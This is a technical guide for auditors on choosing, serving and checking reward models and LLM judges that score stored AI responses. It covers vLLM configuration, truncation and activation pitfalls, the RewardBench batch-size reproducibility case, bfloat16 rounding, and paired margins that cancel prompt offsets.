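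The trained model did much worse on new material. The researchers generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts with two OpenAI models, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. People preferred the story it ranked best only 56.4% of the time. Taste varies, and stories from the same models may be hard to tell apart, but an auditor of AI-written fiction would see results closer to this one than to the 78%.

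### Checking worked answers

When an audit concerns whether an answer is correct, it usually helps if the scorer writes out its check. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* across 14 subjects, including law, health and engineering. They trained four types of scorer from the same base models: scalar models and generative judges, each in one version that grades the whole solution and one that grades each step. Each scorer then picked the best of many solutions to a question.

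The judge that graded whole solutions did best overall, with no notable weakness in any subject. The generative judges also beat the scalar models on medical and legal exam questions from outside the training set. The scalar models needed more varied training data and lost much more accuracy when trained on one subject at a time. These results are better evidence about the two designs than most rankings provide, because the base models were the same. However, the researchers averaged ten verdicts per solution from each judge, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

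Grading each step worked well on short maths problems but poorly on long solutions. When the lowest step score decides the result, one wrongly rejected step is enough to reject a correct solution. A scorer that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, independently of one another, will reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step ones. Step graders also reject solutions that recover from an error. In a maths test with human labels for every step, 15.3% of solutions contained an error but still ended with the right answer. Before choosing a scorer, the auditor has to decide whether such solutions count as correct.

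Even small judges can be more accurate when they reason before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on the original RewardBench, showing them each pair in both orders. With reasoning switched on, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on the reasoning tasks and from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons. The average gain was 10.5 points, with 1.8 times as much computation. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead gained 4.5 points and took eight times as much computation.

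The exception was safety, where the same model scored 95% with a written rubric and 88% with reasoning but no rubric. The rubrics described a correct refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests, so the task was closer to applying a policy than to solving a problem. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on difficult chat and safety even with reasoning, so very small judges can be worse than guessing.

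These gains don't carry over to every task. On the legal pairs, switching reasoning off changed accuracy by less than two points for each of the five judges tested, and one did slightly better without it. The legal responses already included their analysis, so the judges may have had less to work out.

### From a benchmark to an audit

A benchmark score can overstate how well a scorer will do in an audit because the benchmark's pairs are easier to judge. The legal benchmark excluded pairs with nearly equal scores and the story benchmark excluded pairs with nearly equal votes, but an audit of two versions of an assistant contains many such pairs. In RewardBench 2's factuality domain, Malik and colleagues produced many of the wrong responses by telling a model to insert subtle errors. They found that reward models had more trouble with errors that arose naturally, which are the kind an audit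 has to detect.

The factuality labels came from GPT-4o, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a second check, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. A factuality score of 84.6 therefore measures agreement with two older language models on the items where their labels matched. If the audit's standard is the opinion of doctors or lawyers, the score is only a rough guide to a scorer's accuracy.

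The mix of subjects can reverse the ranking. If 70% of the prompts in an audit of a tutoring assistant are maths and 30% are factual questions, weighting the domain scores in those proportions gives Skywork-Reward-V2 79.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85.5, although the scalar model has the higher published average. The auditor can calculate this quickly if the benchmark reports each domain separately.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a scorer's errors favour one version. Suppose two versions are equally good, each truly better on 500 of 1,000 prompts, and the scorer is 80% accurate. If its 200 errors are split equally between the versions, the new version's measured win rate is 50%. If they all favour the new version, it is 70%. One possible cause of this bias is that reward models slightly prefer responses from their own base model, which is covered in the later discussion of related models.

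Developers can also tune their models to popular benchmarks. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 and its predecessor were less closely related for other developers' models than for the team's own. They saw this as a possible sign that the other developers had tuned their models to the older benchmark.

An older scorer may also be less accurate on newer models' answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from weaker, mostly older models and then tested them on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones. The test used difficult maths problems, which the weaker models solved 17 to 26% of the time and the stronger ones 42 to 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of judge and training method. Retraining on the stronger models' answers raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3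 to 7.6 points, so harder material doesn't fully explain the fall. Judges were also up to 10.2 points less accurate on new questions than on questions they had seen in training.

Judges handled the reverse change better. Those trained on stronger models' answers graded weaker models' answers within a few points of judges trained for that purpose. A scorer trained on recent responses is therefore safer for an audit that compares versions released a year apart. Singh and colleagues studied only generative judges, but a scalar model's standard is also fixed at training and probably ages similarly. RewardBench 2 has the same problem because its responses come from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

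The best remedy is for the auditor to have people label a few hundred pairs from the batch, then run each candidate scorer on them. With 300 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. That is enough to rule out a scorer that fails on the audit's language or subject, but not to distinguish between two good ones.

### What a verdict costs

Cost depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it processes. For each token, a language model uses each of its weights in about one multiplication and one addition, which gives a simple rule:

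operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

An 8B scalar model reading 1,500 tokens of prompt and response needs 2 × 8 billion × 1,500, or about 2.4 × 10^13 operations. A 70B judge might process the same 1,500 tokens plus 800 of instructions and 500 of its own critique, for a total of 2,800. That would take about 3.9 × 10^14 operations, roughly 16 times as many. Most of the difference comes from model size, since an 8B judge processing 2,800 tokens would need only 1.9 times as many operations as the scalar model.

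The pairwise figures assume that the 1,500 tokens consist of a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token response. A judge comparing two responses then processes 3,800 tokens per call, and showing each pair in both orders takes two calls. The table applies these figures to 100,000 stored responses. The times assume one graphics processor sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak rate.

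| Job | Model calls | Operations | Processor hours | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar model, each response once | 100,000 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 70B judge, each response once | 100,000 | 3.9 × 10^19 | 27 | 16 |
| 70B judge, two systems, both orders | 100,000 | 5.3 × 10^19 | 37 | 22 |
| 70B judge, ten systems, every pairing, both orders | 900,000 | 4.8 × 10^20 | 333 | 200 |

With two systems, judging each pair in both orders costs only a third more than grading each response separately, because every call covers two responses. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems answering 10,000 prompts produce 45 pairs per prompt, while the scalar model still scores each response once. Comparing every system with a single baseline would reduce the cost of judging to about 40 times that of the scalar model.

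The estimate for the scalar model looks realistic. Malik and colleagues report that an average 8B model takes about eight minutes on RewardBench 2, which has at least 7,460 responses. At that rate, 100,000 responses of similar length would take under two hours.

The rule understates the time judges take, because they generate tokens one at a time. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per solution for their scalar models and 0.0571 seconds for the judge that graded whole solutions, using base models of the same size. The judge gave ten verdicts per solution, so it took about 114 times as long per solution and 11 times as long per verdict. A count of operations might suggest a factor of two or three per verdict. The rule also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a hosted judge of undisclosed size, the provider's price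 is the only practical measure.

Even so, cost alone seldom justifies using the less accurate scorer. At an assumed price of $3 per processor hour, grading all 100,000 responses once costs about $5 with the scalar model and $82 with the 70B judge. Having lawyers or doctors label 300 pairs would cost far more than either. The scalar model's lower cost matters when the batch runs to millions of responses, there are many systems to compare, or the auditor wants to rescore the batch repeatedly with altered text to test for bias. An auditor can also combine the two, scoring everything with the scalar model and sending doubtful cases to a judge.

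### Matching the scorer to the question

The choices below are starting points, which the auditor should confirm on labelled pairs from the batch.

| Audit question | Scorer to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which version gives better general answers in English? | Scalar reward model | It leads RewardBench 2 at a small fraction of a large judge's cost |
| How do ten systems rank on one large batch? | Scalar reward model | Each response needs one score, however many systems there are |
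| Are maths or other worked answers correct? | Judge that reasons first, with a reference answer if possible | Writing out a check raised accuracy sharply on reasoning tasks |
| Are legal or medical answers correct? | Large judge, with a reference answer if possible | Larger judges led on legal pairs, and references raised their accuracy further |
| Does the assistant follow a written safety policy? | Judge with a detailed rubric | A rubric beat unguided reasoning, and the auditor can change the policy without retraining |
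| Does a summary stay faithful to its source? | Metric trained for that question | It agreed with human raters more than large judges did |
| Which stories do readers prefer? | Reward model trained on those readers' choices | It beat untrained judges on Reddit stories, but did little better than chance on AI-written ones |
| Does the response obey an exact rule of format or wording? | A short program | The best model in the RewardBench 2 table was wrong a third of the time |

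## Serving a reward model over a stored batch and checking that its scores repeat

After choosing a reward model, an auditor might run 4,000 responses through it and save the scores. Mistakes at this stage rarely produce an error message. If the software cuts off the end of a response or wraps it in the wrong markers, the model still returns an ordinary-looking number, and the results file contains no trace of the mistake. A response's score can also depend on which other responses the software processed at the same time.

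### From stored responses to saved scores

The auditor first saves every prompt and response to a file, along with an identifier, the name of the system that wrote the response, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. Nobody edits this file afterwards, so a later reader can confirm that the scores belong to these exact responses.

Some evaluation frameworks separate generating from scoring. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, the `--no-score` option saves responses ungraded, and the `inspect score` command grades the saved log later. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* shows how to supply a different scorer in a Python file, and that scorer could pass each response to a reward model and return the number. By default, Inspect writes a new log and keeps any earlier scores beside the new ones, so one log can hold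 a judge's grades and a reward model's scores for the same responses.

This command runs code referenced in the log, and UK AISI's *inspect score* page advises using it only on trusted logs. That matters to an outside auditor whose logs come from the company under evaluation. If the auditor names a scorer, Inspect does not import the log's task file, but it still uses the models specified in the log.

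Next, a script puts each prompt and response into a chat template, which must be the reward model's own even if the assistant used a different one to write the response. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models perform on altered inputs, describes the usual layout: a start marker, the prompt, an end marker, the response and a second end marker, where the model computes its score. Because layouts differ, the researchers used each developer's published configuration where they could find one, and RewardBench's settings otherwise. Some templates insert the current date, which changes the input daily unless the script sets a fixed date.

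The auditor then checks the token count of every templated text against the model's limit. Many programs can truncate long texts automatically, but this spoils the score whichever end they cut. Truncating on the right removes the end of the response, including the final marker. If the prompt alone fills the limit, right truncation removes the whole response, so two responses to the same prompt become identical inputs. Truncating on the left keeps the response but removes the start of the prompt, which may contain the instruction.

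It is safer to leave truncation off and list the responses that don't fit. Dropping them can bias the result, just as a judge's missing grades can, so the audit should state how many were dropped for each version.

The software can now group the texts into batches. Because a graphics processor handles a batch as a rectangular table, many programs pad the shorter texts with extra tokens to the length of the longest one, and use a mask to exclude the padding from the calculation. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* guide shows that a model can return incorrect results if the mask is missing. Sorting the texts by length before batching reduces the padding and saves time.

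The script appends each raw score to a file as soon as it arrives, with the identifier, the hash and the token count. If the job stops after 2,600 responses, the script reads the identifiers in the file and scores the other 1,400. The scores should keep all their digits, since rounding them to one decimal place would create ties. At the end, the auditor checks that every identifier has exactly one score.

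A second file records the settings. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists the ones that matter for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, including the model and tokenizer revisions, the chat template, the number format, the maximum length and the rules for extracting the score. Without a fixed revision, vLLM downloads the default version, which the model's developer may have changed since the audit.

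### Reward models in vLLM

vLLM treats a reward model as a pooling model, its term for a model that returns numbers computed from its hidden states instead of generated text. The auditor starts it with `--runner pooling`, although the program can usually detect the right mode itself. According to vLLM's *Reward Usages*, the task to request is `classify` for a model that gives the whole text one score, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, and `token_classify` for a model that scores every token or every step. A process reward model also needs a setting that identifies its step marker, so that vLLM returns scores only at those positions.

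In a Python script, the function is `LLM.encode` with `pooling_task="classify"`. On a running server, the same request goes to the `/pooling` endpoint, which accepts requests for all pooling models. Older scripts call `LLM.reward`, which vLLM's developers have deprecated and plan to remove in version 0.23. An older edition of vLLM's *Pooling Models* recommended either `LLM.reward` or `token_classify` for rewards. A script that follows this advice with a whole-text model could get 60 numbers for the sky answer, one per token, though only the last is the score.

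vLLM also tries to convert models it doesn't directly support, and it goes by the name of the model's architecture. The current edition of vLLM's *Pooling Models* has a table of these conversions. Names ending in "ForSequenceClassification" become classifiers, as an auditor would want. But names ending in "RewardModel" become embedding models, which return a long vector for each text. The auditor should check that each response gets exactly one number.

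The endpoint accepts either plain text or a list of chat messages. The server applies the chat template to messages, but the auditor has to apply it to plain text beforehand. A list of messages must contain both the user's prompt and the assistant's response. The sample code in vLLM's *Reward* sends a single user message, which is enough to show that the server works but doesn't give the model a response to score.

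According to vLLM's *Classification Usages*, the server adds special tokens such as the start marker to plain text unless the request turns this off. If the template has already added a start marker, the model receives two. For messages, the server doesn't add these tokens by default. Another option, off by default, adds the marker that opens a new assistant turn. Turning it on would make that marker the last token, so the model would compute its score there instead of at the end of the response.

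The sample code also sets the maximum length to 1,024 tokens. That is too short for the 1,500 tokens of prompt and response assumed in the earlier cost estimates, so an auditor who copies the example should raise the limit.

vLLM's developers say they support pooling models mainly for convenience. They don't guarantee that it will be faster than Transformers, the Hugging Face library for which most developers publish their reward models. For a few thousand responses, the reward model developer's own Transformers code may be the simpler choice.

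### Getting the raw score

By default, vLLM usually passes a classifier's output through an activation function before returning it. A setting in the model's configuration can determine which function it uses. Otherwise vLLM chooses by the number of outputs: a sigmoid for one and a softmax for several. Process reward models often have two outputs, for a right and a wrong step, and the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. With a single output s, it would give

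softmax(s) = e^s / e^s = 1

for every response. A results file full of ones is therefore a sign that the software has applied a softmax to an ordinary reward model.

The sigmoid is easier to miss because its results look sensible. It turns the two sky scores, 2.3 and 1.3, into 0.909 and 0.786. The better answer still scores higher, so a count of wins would not change. But the margin shrinks from 1.0 to 0.123, which lowers the preference predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula from 73% to 53%. High scores are compressed most. Scores of 8 and 12 become 0.9997 and 0.999994, and above roughly 17.5 the result rounds to exactly 1 even in 32-bit precision.

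To get the raw score, the auditor sets `use_activation` to false, either in each request or in the server's pooler configuration. If a batch's scores have already gone through the sigmoid, ln(p / (1 − p)) recovers the original score from each result p, unless rounding has made p exactly 1.

Before the activation, vLLM can also subtract `logit_mean` from the score and divide the result by `logit_sigma`. The subtraction doesn't change the margins, but dividing by 2 would halve them. Both settings are off by default, and an auditor who wants raw scores should confirm that they are still off.

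### Prefix caching and unsupported hardware

Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the model would normally process that prompt twice. Prefix caching stores the intermediate results for the prompt and reuses them for the second response. With a 500-token prompt and two 1,000-token responses, the model processes 2,500 tokens instead of 3,000, or one-sixth fewer. The reduction is larger when ten systems answer the same prompts.

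Prefix caching changes how much text the processor handles at once, which can slightly change the rounding. The sample commands in vLLM's *Batch Invariance* for Huawei's Ascend processors turn it off for repeatable output. Caching is reasonable for a large batch if the auditor has measured its effect, but it should be off during repeatability tests, or the second run will reuse results from the first.

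Some hardware can't serve reward models through vLLM. When AWS last updated *Pooling models on Trainium* in August 2026, Amazon's Trainium chips supported only the embedding task, not `classify` or `token_classify`. The embedding task would not give the right score because it returns the hidden state h scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying that by the reward model's weights w would give the true score divided by the original length of h, which differs from response to response.

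### The RewardBench reproducibility case

In 2024, the team behind RewardBench released a command-line tool that measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in any preference dataset. A user then reported a strange result. On a test set from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-labelled comparisons, one model's accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with a batch size of 2 and 48.0% with a batch size of 3. Neither the model nor the data had changed. (The model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, rates harmfulness, so an accuracy below 50% is less odd than it looks.)

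Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the investigation that followed. The team put five copies of one text into a single batch and scored them with a model of the older DeBERTa type. The scores should have been equal, but they were −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest gap, 0.77, would count as a 68% preference for one copy over another. The Transformers library did not properly support batches for this kind of model, and gave no warning. When the team ran the same check on a model of another type, all five scores were −1.1133.

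The investigation also found that, with truncation on, one tokenizer cut off the ends of long texts without adding the end marker its settings required. Transformers computed the score at the first end marker outside the padding, so without that marker the model had no correct position to read from. This method was especially fragile because many models use the same token for padding and for the end of a text.

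Incorrect chat templates, including one used in the original report, added to the variation. Many published models also had the wrong number of outputs. Transformers provides one score per class, and a normal reward model should have a single class, but some developers had left the number of classes at two or more, which makes it unclear which score is the reward. (ArmoRM-style models have several outputs on purpose.) The team also found that a common tool for distributing data across processors can add or drop items from an evaluation set. The count of identifiers at the end of a run would reveal this.

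The team switched off truncation in its code and moved the padding to the left of the text. It then repeated the test on 985 prompts. The table shows accuracy in per cent. A dash means that Interconnects lists no result.

| Model and setup | Batch size 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, wrong template, before the changes | 43.1 | – | – | 47.7 | – |
| Beaver, wrong template, after the changes | 46.6 | 47.8 | 47.9 | 46.7 | 46.5 |
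| Beaver, correct template, after the changes | 45.2 | – | 46.0 | 45.6 | 46.1 |
| OpenAssistant 1.4B, after the changes | 59.0 | – | – | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| A stronger model, after the changes | 76.4 | – | – | 77.1 | 77.6 |

For Beaver with the wrong template, the changes reduced the variation from 4.6 points to 1.4. Correcting the template raised the average score of the preferred responses from about 2.7 to 3.6 but slightly lowered accuracy, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy might have kept the wrong template.

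Accuracy varied by about one point for both the stronger model, which had an average margin of 2.6, and OpenAssistant, which had 0.8. These results give little support to the team's suspicion that models with wider margins would be less sensitive to this noise. The team added the average margin to the tool's output, but an average doesn't show how many pairs have margins close enough to zero for their verdicts to change.

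Ties may explain some of the pattern. In four of the five rows, accuracy is lowest at batch size 1. If the tool counted equal scores as errors, nearly identical responses that tied at that size would always count against the model. In larger batches, rounding noise would separate them and put about half of the pairs in the right order, raising accuracy without improving the model. Right truncation could have produced more ties by making inputs identical, which would fit the large gain at batch size 1 after the team turned truncation off. Interconnects doesn't test this explanation, but the possibility is a good reason to count ties separately.

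The team concluded that an error of 1 to 3% was unavoidable for most accuracy results. In the example audit, an error of up to 3 percentage points could move a 58% win rate to anywhere from 55% to 61%.

### What has changed since 2024

Developers have since corrected some of these faults. In Transformers, *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* changed how the library finds the token where a classifier computes its score. One model type, BioGPT, until June 2026 kept an older method that located the last non-padding token by counting the non-padding tokens, which works only if the padding comes after the text.

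If the 60-token sky answer has 40 padding tokens in front of it, the real tokens occupy positions 41 to 100, but the old method reads position 60, which holds the answer's twentieth token. The score then reflects only the first third of the text. Sun notes in *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* that this gave wrong results without raising an error. Left padding was part of the RewardBench team's remedy, but it caused the error in this code, so the auditor has to test the padding setting with the particular model and software version.

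Serving programs can now also remove the dependence on batch size. SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, gained a deterministic mode in 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of differences between supposedly identical runs. vLLM has a similar mode in beta, which the auditor turns on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. This mode uses calculation methods whose results don't depend on batch size or request order.

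vLLM's batch-invariant mode needs fairly recent hardware and may slow scoring down. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists only text-generating models as tested. These include base models of the kind behind Skywork-Reward-V2, so the mode will probably work for reward models too, but an auditor should confirm this.

### How rounding changes a score

The variation that remained after the RewardBench team's changes comes largely from rounding. Most model weights and intermediate results are in 16-bit formats, which keep only two or three significant decimal digits, so the order in which the processor adds numbers affects the total.

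In bfloat16, the most common of these formats, the order of addition can change the result. The format cannot represent any number between 8 and 8.0625. Adding 8 + 0.03 + 0.03 from left to right gives 8, because 8.03 rounds back to 8 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.06, and 8.06 rounds up to 8.0625. Real programs keep extra digits while they add, so their errors are smaller, but a forward pass contains billions of additions, and the software splits them up differently for different batch sizes.

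The bfloat16 format stores seven binary digits after the leading 1, so it can represent 128 (2^7) evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 8 and 16, the step is therefore 8/128, or 1/16. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, stores ten digits, so its steps are one-eighth as large.

| Score between | Step in bfloat16 | Step in float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0078 | 0.0010 |
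| 2 and 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0020 |
| 4 and 8 | 0.0313 | 0.0039 |
| 8 and 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0078 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.1250 | 0.0156 |

If a reward model's final layer works in bfloat16, responses that should score 11.29 and 11.33 both get 11.3125 and tie. Responses that should score 11.27 and 11.29 get 11.25 and 11.3125, which makes the margin about three times as large as it should be. The prompt offset therefore affects precision, since a model whose scores cluster around 12 loses more detail than one whose scores cluster around 1, even if their margins mean the same thing.

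When margins spread over a range much wider than one step, the share of pairs that tie is roughly the step size multiplied by the density of margins at zero. For margins that follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, that density is 0.4. With a step of 1/16, about 2.5% of pairs tie, or 50 of the 2,000 in the example. A script that records a win only when the new version scores higher would count all 50 as wins for the old version. This lowers the new version's win rate by 1.25 percentage points compared with splitting the ties equally.

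*Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) describes the same problem with ties in search engines that rank documents by low-precision scores. Running only the final scoring step in float32, a 32-bit format, removed most of the ties and took almost no extra time or memory. vLLM already runs the last layer in float32 by default, according to Embeddings Benchmark's *vllm wrapper* documentation. However, the hidden state still comes from 16-bit calculations, so the last few digits of a score like 11.2903 in the results file may be noise.

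Running the whole model in float32 removes nearly all of the noise, but it makes vLLM very slow and raises the memory needed for an 8-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 to 32 gigabytes. Auditors can use float32 only for a test sample and for pairs with very small margins.

Other software changes can also change the scores. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compares two standard ways of computing attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. In float32 their outputs agreed to within 0.0001, but in bfloat16 they didn't agree. The settings file should therefore record the attention method as well as the number format.

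Float16 rounds more finely than bfloat16 but cannot hold numbers above 65,504. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that values from Google's Gemma-3-4B exceeded this limit, and 80% of the values stored in float16 were invalid. By default, vLLM runs models published in float32 in float16. A Gemma-based reward model could fail for this reason, so the script should stop if it receives a score that isn't a valid number.

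### How many verdicts rounding changes

Khatri measured the effect on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states much as a reward model's last layer does. He trained 768 of them to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, then varied the batch size and number format. When the text stayed the same, 0.076% of verdicts changed, which would be one or two of the 2,000 in the example. When he used float32 and varied only the batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

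Sentiment and spam are usually clear-cut, however, and the texts were short. Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Context Attention*, saw larger changes when a 4-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions about novels in bfloat16. They took each option's score directly from the model's output, without generating text. Changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved these scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and changed five or six of 225 answers, depending on how they chose the answer. Repeating a run with the same batch size gave exactly the same scores.

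The rate of changed verdicts was about thirty times higher than in Khatri's tests. Long passages, coarse steps in the output and close options probably all contributed. Reward models also have to distinguish between close options, but neither study tested a reward model, so an auditor can't apply either study's rate to reward models.

Both studies show that accuracy is a poor measure of repeatability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Khatri found that differences in accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. The auditor should therefore compare two runs pair by pair.

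### Why judges vary more

A generative judge has the same rounding noise, but the noise can change the text it writes. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the judge picks. The judge then continues from a different word and may reach a different verdict.

Khatri found that in bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by the twentieth token the two runs differed for 25%. The probes' verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text had diverged, compared with only 0.12 to 0.15% where the tokens matched.

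These differences can grow larger when a model reasons at length. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied by up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in response length when researchers changed the batch size and the number and type of processors. They had set the model to always pick the most probable token, so none of the variation came from sampling.

Hosted judges vary for similar reasons, and the auditor has less control over them. Yagubyan found that even at temperature zero, 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 7.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's disagreed with the usual verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of judge-based leaderboards, lists three likely causes: varying batch sizes, differences between the provider's machines, and mixture-of-experts models, where other customers' requests can affect which parts of the model process a text. It recommends running the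 judge at least five times and reporting both the share of items whose verdict ever changes and how often the verdict changes on those items.

An auditor who runs a scalar model on their own hardware can measure the same problem in minutes and usually fix it. This helps when someone else may need to reproduce the audit.

### An acceptance test

Before scoring the full batch, the auditor can run a fixed set of inputs through the finished setup. A thousand pairs from the batch is a good size. By the earlier estimate, an 8B model scores these 2,000 responses in about two minutes, so there is time for several runs. The set should include the longest and shortest responses, because padding and truncation errors affect them most.

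| Check | Procedure | Pass if | Likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Score the developer's published examples with the developer's code, then on the auditor's server | The scores agree, apart from rounding | Wrong template, missing end marker, active sigmoid |
| Copies | Put five copies of one response in a single batch | All five scores are equal | Faulty batching |
| Repeat | Score the same batches twice, with caching off | All the scores are identical | Changed software or hardware, unstable calculation methods |
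| Batch size | Score the 1,000 pairs at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 64, in shuffled order | Few verdicts change, all of them in pairs with small margins | Padding errors, low precision |

The reference check comes first because the other three can't detect an error that affects every run equally. If the developer has published no example scores, the auditor can create a reference by running the developer's code in float32 on one response at a time, which avoids padding.

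vLLM assembles its own batches from the requests that are waiting, so sending eight responses together doesn't guarantee a batch of eight. The auditor can cap the number of texts it processes at once instead. For each run, the record should include the largest and the median change in score, the number of ties, and the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. If most of the changes favour one version of the assistant, something other than rounding is probably at work, such as a padding error that affects the version with shorter answers. Even a perfect result has a margin of error: if no verdict changes in 1,000 pairs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

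The largest change in score also limits how far the full batch's win rate can move. If no score moves by more than 0.1, a verdict can change only when the margin is below 0.2, since one score could rise by 0.1 while the other falls by 0.1. Suppose 60 of the 2,000 pairs have margins that small. Rounding could then move the 58% win rate by at most three points, and only if all 60 verdicts changed in the same direction. This limit is approximate because a few scores in the full batch may move more than any in the test. The auditor can rescore those 60 pairs in float32, which takes little time even on a slow setup, and use the new scores for their verdicts.

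## Turning raw scores into comparisons, rates and thresholds

The results file now holds 4,000 reproducible scores. Preference training gives no fixed meaning to comparisons between scores from different prompts. An auditor who averages the scores for each version, or counts the responses that score above a pass mark, mixes scores from different prompts and so relies on these comparisons.

### The prompt offset

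Take a reward model r and any function c that depends only on the prompt. A second model adds c to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

For two responses to the same prompt, the addition cancels:

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Predicted preferences and the training loss therefore stay the same, as with the sky answers. Accuracy on same-prompt benchmarks and best-of-N choices also stay the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this proof. A model could add 8 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 3 from the score of every answer about tax, and no comparison within a prompt would reveal it.

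A trained network still has to return some number, so its scores for each prompt include some offset, which depends partly on the starting weights and the training examples. Neural networks also tend to give similar inputs similar scores, so prompts on related subjects probably have related offsets. But *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn how strong preferences are, points out that if the training data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, there is no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

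The offsets are large in practice. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored responses from HelpSteer2 with six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Differences between prompts, rather than between responses to the same prompt, accounted for 34 to 64% of the variation in scores. That share was about zero in the human helpfulness ratings for the same prompts.

Some of the offset comes from the responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same question share a subject and a form. The prompt's wording also affects the score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a Skywork reward model scored the same response differently when only a demographic detail in the prompt changed.

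An offset can also contain real information. In the original HelpSteer dataset, where human ratings do differ between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses with the highest raw scores. Their average helpfulness was 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting each prompt's typical score, estimated from separately generated responses, lowered this average by 0.07 to 0.33 for all six models. The raw scores had partly identified the prompts with better answers, which helps a developer filtering training data. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone how much of an offset is information and how much is arbitrary.

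### How an average can reverse the result

Suppose two assistants, A and B, answer two types of prompt. A scores one point higher than B on each type, but the two assistants answer the types in different proportions.

| | Score on type p | Score on type q | Share of type p | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5 | −3 | one quarter | −1 |
| Assistant B | 4 | −4 | three quarters | 2 |

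A's mean is ¼ × 5 + ¾ × (−3) = −1, and B's is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × (−4) = 2. B's mean is three points higher, although A scores higher on both types. Adding 8 to every score on type q changes no predicted preference, but A then scores 5 on both types and B scores 4, so their means become 5 and 4. The original and shifted reward models agree on every preference but give opposite results about whether A or B is better.

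The problem appears whenever the two sets of prompts differ. An auditor might compare logs from different months, or drop one version's overlong responses but keep the other version's responses to the same prompts. A claim that one assistant is worse at law than at cooking has the same problem.

Comparing A with B separately within each type would fix this example, because every type q prompt has the same offset. Real offsets vary between prompts on the same subject, so comparing within subjects solves only part of the problem. It works better for a company to send each conversation to one version at random, because the average offset is then the same for both versions apart from chance. The offsets add noise but don't favour either version.

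### Paired margins and their intervals

The simplest remedy is to give both versions the same prompts and work from the margins:

mᵢ = r(xᵢ, new response) − r(xᵢ, old response)

The offset cancels in each margin, so it cannot affect anything calculated from the margins, such as their average, the share that are positive (the win rate) or the average predicted preference. With ten systems, the auditor can subtract the average of all ten scores on a prompt from each system's score, provided every system answered that prompt. This leaves the differences between systems unchanged.

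Pairing also makes the comparison more precise for a given number of prompts. Suppose scores have variance V, and a share s of it comes from differences between prompts. The difference between two means has variance 2V/n if each version answers its own n randomly chosen prompts, and 2(1 − s)V/n if both answer the same n, assuming the rest of the variation is independent. If s is one half, pairing needs half as many prompts per version for the same precision.

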